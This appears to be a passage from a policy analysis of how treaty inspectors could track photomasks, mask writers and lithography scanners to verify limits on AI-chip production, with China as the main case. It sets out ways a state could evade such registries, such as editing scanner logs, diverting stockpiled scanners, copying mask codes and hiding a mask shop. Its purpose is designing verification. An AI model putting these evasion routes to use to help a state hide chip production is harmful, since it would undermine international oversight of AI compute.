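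Prinano, a start-up in Hangzhou, is the best-known Chinese maker of imprint machines. In August 2025 it delivered a stepping machine, which stamps the wafer one field at a time, to a domestic maker of specialised chips. According to the Chinese electronics site EEFocus (2025), the resist left under the stamped pattern was less than 10 nm thick and varied by less than 2 nm. EEFocus says this is the only imprint machine in China to have begun process development for advanced chips below 20 nm. The work so far has been research trials for memory, displays, photonics and packaging.

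In June 2026, Prinano next announced that it had used a different machine to validate mass production of photonic chips on 200 mm wafers, at a tenth of the usual cost. Photonic chips guide light instead of electric current. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes a continuing debate about nanoimprint's volumes, yields and value for other kinds of chips. The scepticism seems justified, because photonic chips have few layers and fairly large features, so making them doesn't test the alignment or defect control that a processor needs. The template also touches every field it prints, so a trapped particle can damage the template and spoil each later field.

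Nanoimprint still requires an electron-beam writer to draw the template. Drawing a template is harder than drawing a photomask, because a template prints at full size and its placement errors reach the wafer without being reduced. The university machine in Shanghai can write templates for experiments, but its 12 nm errors would ruin a processor with dozens of layers. Only the newest multi-beam writers, with placement errors of little more than a nanometre, come close to what such a chip needs. Guo and colleagues report that NuFlare, which makes these writers, has extended its research to nanoimprint.

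Nanoimprint templates are easier to write than masks only because they are smaller. A template's pattern covers a single field of about 8.6 square centimetres, a sixteenth of a mask's writing area, so a slow machine could finish a template in days but would need months for a mask. A future research machine with much better placement accuracy could therefore be useful for making nanoimprint templates before it was useful for making masks.

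Nanoimprint templates also weaken the link between writers and chips. A template wears out quickly, so manufacturers have an electron-beam writer make one master and then stamp working copies from it onto fresh plates. One writing job can supply a plant for as long as the master survives. A registry that counted only plates that came off a writer would leave out the copies, so it would also have to cover the copying machines and the blank plates they use. The Wassenaar list already controls some imprint machines and their templates, so treaty members could start from its definition. While nanoimprint remains in trials for processors, the simplest precaution is to include templates in the treaty's definition of a mask, so that shops must declare them from the beginning.

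### How long would a new writer take?

IMS took about 15 years to go from its turn to electron beams after 2001 to a production machine in 2016. Seven of those years came after Intel's first investment, even with large chipmakers and mask makers as partners. The last three came after IMS had an alpha machine (an early test version) in 2013.

NuFlare started from a stronger position because it already led the market for VSB writers and could reuse its knowledge of stages, electron guns and correction software. It planned to release its first multi-beam model, the MBM-1000, at the end of 2017. The MBM-2000, designed for high output at the 3 nm generation, followed in 2021, and a faster version came in 2022. *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* (Yasuda, Motosugi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the MBM-3000, with a current density of 3.6 A/cm², had been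 on the market since 2023. Most of the delay was in getting the first machine to work reliably, and improved models then came every year or two.

A VSB writer is simpler, and a state that wanted only 7 nm-class DUV masks could aim for one. Soon after the Japanese research programme of the late 1990s, Toshiba Machine sold a writer for 180 nm to 150 nm chips, and NuFlare reached the EBM-8000 about 13 years later. That pace followed demand, since customers wanted a slightly better machine every few years and had no use for a much more advanced one. A newcomer could skip the intermediate models because it would already know that the design works and what accuracy to aim for.

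China would have other advantages over the pioneers. It has engineers who have spent years running mask writers, including the TSMC and SMIC mask shop veterans on Guanshi's mask team, and it has imported writers to study. Chinese electron microscope companies already make columns and electron guns, which writers also need. Beijing's city government pays up to 30 percent of the contract price of the first units of important new equipment. China has also just begun producing its own immersion scanners, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), so its planners can organise a project of this size.

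A Chinese maker would also face obstacles that IMS and NuFlare did not. Export controls restrict many of the finished parts, and the company couldn't count on foreign mask shops to test its machine and report the faults. For a multi-beam writer, the main hurdle would be the blanking chip. Guo and colleagues say low manufacturing yields for such parts remain one of the technology's main constraints. Chinese chip plants could probably make the chip's electronics, but adding the holes and electrodes without leaving a cluster of dead beams is harder.

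A determined state with China's resources could plausibly build a VSB writer good enough for 7 nm-class DUV masks in 5 to 10 years, and a multi-beam writer good enough for EUV masks in 8 to 15 years. These ranges are inferred from the histories of two companies. A secret programme could be at the short end because it would need only one working machine rather than a commercial product. A state without an electron microscope industry would take longer. China's starting date is also uncertain, because some of its work is unannounced and may already be several years old.

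New machines can write masks well before their makers sell them. IMS had placed test machines with partners before it launched a product, so a registry that covered only commercial models would have missed them for up to three years. Members should therefore have to declare a prototype, and the laboratory that built it, as soon as it can expose a full six-inch plate.

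## How would mask and scanner registries fare against three kinds of cheating?

Inspectors with a scanner registry could catch a declared plant that prints more chips than it reports, if they could also read the scanners' logs. A mask registry would hardly help with that, but it would be more useful against a hidden plant, which needs masks months before it can deliver a chip. Neither registry would work well against a state that builds its own scanners and mask writers, because inspectors would have no foreign sales records to compare with its declarations. China is part of the way there. Its chipmakers tested Chinese-built immersion scanners in 2026, but no Chinese company appears to sell a writer for advanced masks.

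| Kind of cheating | Alarm from a mask registry | Alarm from a scanner registry | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared plant prints unreported wafers of a declared design | almost none | more exposures in the logs than the reported wafers need | weeks, if inspectors receive logs monthly |
| A hidden plant prints a new AI chip with diverted scanners | a missing writer, or plates that a shop can't account for | missing scanners | up to a year, if inspectors count machines yearly |
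| A state builds a complete line with its own machines | none, unless it imported the writer | none, unless the scanners contain traceable foreign parts | unpredictable, because it depends on informants and intelligence agencies |

### Unreported wafers from a declared plant

Suppose a plant with three EUV scanners reports 80,000 wafers of an AI processor a year but prints 100,000. At 38 working chips per wafer, the unreported wafers hold about 760,000 processors, nearly as many as Huawei shipped in 2025. The plant would not need to order extra masks, because even if each EUV mask lasted only 60,000 wafers, two copies of each would be enough for either total.

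Counting the scanners would not expose the plant either. At Patel's 75 wafers an hour, three EUV scanners could finish about 118,000 wafers a year with 15 EUV layers each, enough for either the reported or the actual total. But the extra wafers take 300,000 EUV exposures, about half a year's work for one scanner. An inspector who compared the exposures logged each month with the reported wafers would notice the gap within weeks, as long as the logs were genuine.

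A dishonest plant would edit its logs, so inspectors would want records from someone else. The specialist @lithos_graphein writes that ASML's scanners generate machine data that even the plants running them can't see. @lithos_graphein doesn't list what the data contain, but they probably include some measure of use, because a maker needs that to plan maintenance. A treaty body could ask ASML for those figures, but it would lose this source wherever ASML stopped servicing the machines.

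The plant would also have to package the extra processors and fit them with memory. Inspectors who followed each chip from fabrication to installation, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft proposes, would have another chance to notice them.

### A hidden plant with diverted scanners

Chinese companies already have ways to get scanners that export controls bar them from buying. Dutch and US rules ban sales of less advanced immersion scanners only to named companies. Those companies can obtain the scanners illegally through unrestricted firms, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes substitute companies that received chipmaking tools unavailable to restricted firms.

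Stockpiles would make diversion easier. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*. Stockpiling isn't suspicious in itself, but a scanner in a crate has no exposure log or service visits, so its owner could send it elsewhere and keep reporting it as stored unless inspectors opened the crate.

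A hidden plant might need only three immersion scanners, plus a few older machines for the coarse layers. Printing 12,000 wafers of a 7 nm-class chip a year, with 80 exposures each, would take about a million exposures. That is less than half the theoretical annual maximum for one immersion scanner, and the other two would allow for breakdowns and waiting. At a 20 percent yield, the plant would make about 150,000 chips the size of an H100 a year.

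Finding three missing scanners takes more work than finding one missing mask writer. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that scanners were missing, inspectors would have to check about 190 of China's roughly 350 advanced immersion scanners, chosen at random. If the missing machines could be any of the 1,400 ASML DUV systems in China, they would have to check about 750. China probably has a few dozen advanced mask writers. If it has 40, inspectors would have to check 36 of them for the same chance of finding one missing.

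The mask registry loses its advantage if the state leaves its mask writers in place and diverts plates from a declared shop. Inspectors would then depend on counting blanks and rejected masks, which is slower and easier to cheat.

Treaty members would first need a reliable initial list of scanners, and the public figures are hard to reconcile. CNAS says Chinese buyers took 70 percent of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024. ASML shipped 129 that year, according to Tom's Hardware, so China would have received about 90. Yet AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts China's imports of all DUV machines at about 180 for 2021 to 2024. For both figures to be right, China would have to have imported only about 30 a year in the other three years, which seems low. ASML's delivery records would resolve the discrepancy. Keeping the list current would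 then be manageable, since ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

A diverted scanner would also miss its maintenance. CNAS cites a manufacturing expert who says ASML's tools need the company's attention about every six months. If ASML were unable to visit a machine, it could therefore report this well before the next yearly count. CNAS expects China's immersion scanners to degrade significantly within a year without service, though it makes that estimate while arguing for a ban on servicing. A secret plant could also keep a few machines running with parts from other scanners.

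If scanners were diverted just after a yearly count, inspectors might not notice for nearly 12 months. The plant using them would place a new mask order four to six months before it made its first chips. Monthly visits to mask shops could therefore expose the plant before the next scanner count, provided that a declared shop made the masks.

### A state that builds its own machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest scanner maker and sells dry (non-immersion) machines. SMEE says these have helped leading Chinese chipmakers produce more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. This is a company's claim in a state newspaper, but it is plausible because the machines use older light sources that print only coarse patterns. A secret plant could use them to print many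 of an AI chip's coarse layers.

The finer layers need immersion scanners, and the evidence for Chinese-made ones is more mixed. SMEE reportedly introduced one for 28 nm chips in 2023, but Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* found no sign that SMEE had mass-produced it or that any chipmaker had adopted it for volume production.

A July 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, identified another maker, the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the buyers.

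It is unclear whether the first machines had arrived by then. On 29 July, The Straits Times described deliveries as still to come. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported the next day that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In August, Korea JoongAng Daily still expected supplies to begin, mainly for 28 nm chips in cars and home appliances.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's scanner has projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry think the lenses may have come from China's second-hand market, according to 聯合新聞網. The Financial Times also reports that SMIC is using the scanner with multiple patterning to make 7 nm chips. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, but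 if they are right, the machine can already do what a secret plant would need.

Forecasts for commercial production are much more cautious. The bank UBS expects Chinese immersion scanners to reach high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects machines good enough for commercial 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. It compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML then took 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm, and at the same pace China would get there between 2033 and 2036.

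A secret line needs much less than a commercial one. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that a handful of machines falls well short of high-volume manufacturing, where yield, alignment, speed and reliability all matter. But a government might accept poor speed and reliability. Suppose five Chinese scanners each managed a tenth of an ASML machine's maximum output. Together they could make 1.2 million exposures a year, enough for 15,000 wafers of a 7 nm-class chip. That is about 190,000 chips the size of an H100 at a 20 percent yield, or nearly 50,000 at 5 percent.

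China's EUV scanner is much further away. Engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly a whole factory floor. It can generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, according to TrendForce (2026), citing a Reuters investigation. According to AI Futures Project, the machine reportedly contains parts from older ASML scanners and from second-hand markets. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, but gave no date (iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)).

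Some other EUV claims have not held up or are hard to check. Reports in 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production that year never had a primary source, according to Tom's Hardware. The start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source at a Shanghai fair in 2026 without switching it on, and says commercialising it will take three to five more years (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML's best source produces 600 watts, and a light source is only one part of a scanner. UBS expects no viable Chinese EUV scanner within a decade, while AI Futures Project estimates one will arrive in the late 2030s. For now, a secret Chinese line would almost certainly use DUV light.

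The scanner registry is weakening sooner than the mask registry because some of China's new scanners will come from Aishengna, and inspectors would have to rely on the company's own count of how many it had built. Nearly all of China's advanced mask writers came from companies in Japan and Austria, which can tell inspectors where they sent them. A Chinese line with domestic scanners would probably still need an imported mask writer today. That could change within 5 to 10 years, or sooner if a Chinese laboratory already has an unannounced machine.

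Members could reduce the weakness by registering scanner makers as well as scanners. Inspectors would count machines as they left the factory and track the lenses and light sources that go into them. Aishengna shows how hard it would be to find a maker that stayed off the list. The company was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Reuters was the first to identify it as the scanner's maker, nearly three years after its founding. Corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng. Inspectors could search such records for other companies, but they would probably need an informant to know which companies mattered.

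Opinions differ on whether tighter export controls would speed up China's development of its own scanners. @lithos_graphein argues that selling China some immersion scanners keeps domestic rivals out of its chip plants. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, also thinks the controls may push Chinese chipmakers to work with local toolmakers. CNAS argues that China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and would continue regardless. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese plants have mostly avoided inferior domestic scanners when they could get ASML's, which supports the view that sales slow the adoption of domestic scanners. If they do, a treaty that allowed registered sales and servicing would keep the scanner registry useful for longer.

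### Which is easier to hide?

A mask shop is easier to hide than a chip plant, and finished masks are easier to hide than either. The table gives rough estimates, not published specifications, for a secret programme with one 7 nm-class design. It includes EUV for comparison.

| | Space | Power | Outside help | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | a tall hall, with support equipment on the floor below | about a megawatt | frequent | one, for a small EUV plant |
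| Immersion scanner | a large clean room | 100–200 kilowatts | about every six months | about three |
| The rest of the chip plant | thousands of square metres of clean room | several megawatts | many suppliers | a hundred machines or more |
| Mask writer | a large, vibration-free room | tens of kilowatts | calibration and spare parts | one |
| The rest of the mask shop | a few hundred square metres | a few hundred kilowatts | several suppliers | about ten machines |
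| Finished mask set | a small cupboard | none | none | 78–95 plates |

A mask is about 15 cm square and 6 mm thick, and weighs about 320 grams. Without their protective cases, eighty masks make a stack half a metre high that weighs 26 kilograms. The mask shop could therefore be hundreds of kilometres from the chip plant. It would fit inside a university or a display factory, where neighbours would expect a clean room.

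The chip plant is more conspicuous, mainly because the etching, deposition and cleaning machines around its scanners use large amounts of electricity, gases and very pure water. Even so, a plant of this size could pass for one that makes car chips. Large equipment can also stay out of public view. Reuters did not report China's EUV prototype until December 2025, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier.

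The easiest place to hide the line might be a declared plant. Its owner could say that its scanners were printing ordinary chips but use unregistered masks in some of them. The building, power use and scanner count would match the declaration, so inspectors would have to find out which masks the scanners were using.

### Matching masks with scanners

A scanner presumably logs each mask's identifying code with the date and the number of wafers. A registry could compare these logs with the mask shops' delivery records. A mask that appeared in only the logs or only the delivery records would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one.

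| What the records show | Possible cheating | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop sends masks to a site with no registered scanner | a hidden plant | storage, repair or inspection |
| A scanner prints with a mask that no registered shop made | a hidden mask writer | an old mask, a calibration plate or an import from a non-member |
| Masks reach a declared plant, but no scanner uses them | the plant passed them to a hidden one | spares or a cancelled product |
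| The same code appears at two sites, or one mask prints far more wafers than it should survive | a copied code | a clerical error |

Comparing mask shop records with scanner logs would make it harder to hide only the mask shop or only the scanners. A state with hidden scanners and a declared mask shop would have to explain where the masks went. A state with a hidden mask shop and declared scanners would have to falsify the scanner logs. The comparison would find nothing if a state hid both, as it would with a complete undeclared production line.

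Using both registries would work better than using either alone. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a hidden plant, the two together would have a 75 percent chance. The real chance would probably be lower, because one government could coordinate both deceptions, making the registries more likely to fail together.

Inspectors would need the mask shops' delivery records, the scanner logs and the right to visit mask shops and chip plants without notice. They would not need to see the patterns on the masks. The most sensitive figure is the number of wafers printed with each mask, since a competitor could use it to work out how many chips a customer was buying. A computer under joint control could compare the records and report only the mismatches. Plants could also report wafer numbers in broad bands, though that would make unreported production harder to detect.

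Copied codes would be hard to detect from records alone. A plant could put the code of a declared mask on an undeclared one and use the two on different days. During a surprise visit, inspectors could take the mask out of a scanner and check the registry number in the glass, but this would interrupt production, so they could not do it often. These checks would be most needed at companies with their own mask shops, like SMIC, which could falsify both sets of records so that they match.

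### Replace scanners, back them up or leave masks alone?

No published author appears to hold any of the three views below in these terms, so each is a constructed argument.

One reason to register masks instead of scanners is that there are far fewer advanced mask writers than DUV scanners. Another is that Chinese toolmakers have begun to deliver their own scanners, or are about to, but have no comparable mask writer. Every processor needs masks, whichever scanner prints it, and a mask order gives some warning of production. An inspectorate with a small budget might get more from checking a few dozen writers in China than from checking 1,400 scanners.

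A mask registry would not detect a declared plant making unreported wafers, which may be the simplest way to cheat. A state could also keep using masks it made before the treaty. The small number of mask writers is less of an advantage than it looks, because a secret programme needs only one. For plants that use EUV, registering writers has no advantage in numbers, since EUV scanners are about as few as advanced mask writers.

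A more modest proposal is to add mask writers to a scanner registry as a second layer. A cheating state would then have to hide two kinds of equipment with different suppliers and service engineers. The added cost would be small, because inspectors would visit only a few hundred more machines a year. Baker studied three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each. Those systems combined several methods. This record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

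Adding mask registration to scanner registration would help most against a hidden plant with diverted scanners, and least against unreported wafers. It would help against a complete undeclared line only until the state could build its own mask writer. These benefits are enough to justify registering mask writers. The case for tracking every mask is weaker, because a shop can hide a mask set among its rejects unless inspectors check those too.

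The objection to any mask registry is that it would burden thousands of customers who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose chip designers introduce 50 new AI processors a year, each with 90 masks, and order every mask twice on average because of corrections and spares. That comes to 9,000 masks, or about 1.5 percent of the roughly 600,000 the industry makes. The other 98.5 percent are used to make chips for phones, cars, appliances and other products. The designers of those chips would have to trust an international body with their delivery dates and suppliers. Small mask shops would have to do the paperwork, and customers who already complain about delivery times might wait longer. Koopmanschap and Barten's view that secret plants can't make frontier AI chips today supports this objection, since it makes the burden look premature.

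The financial burden would probably be small. A registry of electron-beam masks that cost $50 million a year (an assumed figure) and covered 180,000 masks would cost about $280 per mask, compared with about $130,000 for an average mask in a 7 nm set. The confidentiality burden is more serious, but most of it comes from tracking plates and matching them with scanners. A list of mask writers would reveal nothing about customers' orders.

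The objection also applies to DUV scanners, which mostly print ordinary chips. A treaty body that accepted it in full could register only EUV scanners and would miss the 7 nm plants China already has. Members could reduce the intrusion by limiting plate records to mask sets that include EUV masks or several fine masks for one layer. That would exclude most car and appliance chips but still include advanced phone processors.

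How much intrusion is worthwhile depends on what the treaty limits. If it restricts only the largest training runs, a hidden plant that makes a few thousand chips a year is a minor threat, and plate records would be hard to justify. Under a limit as low as 16 H100s, the same plant would be a serious breach.
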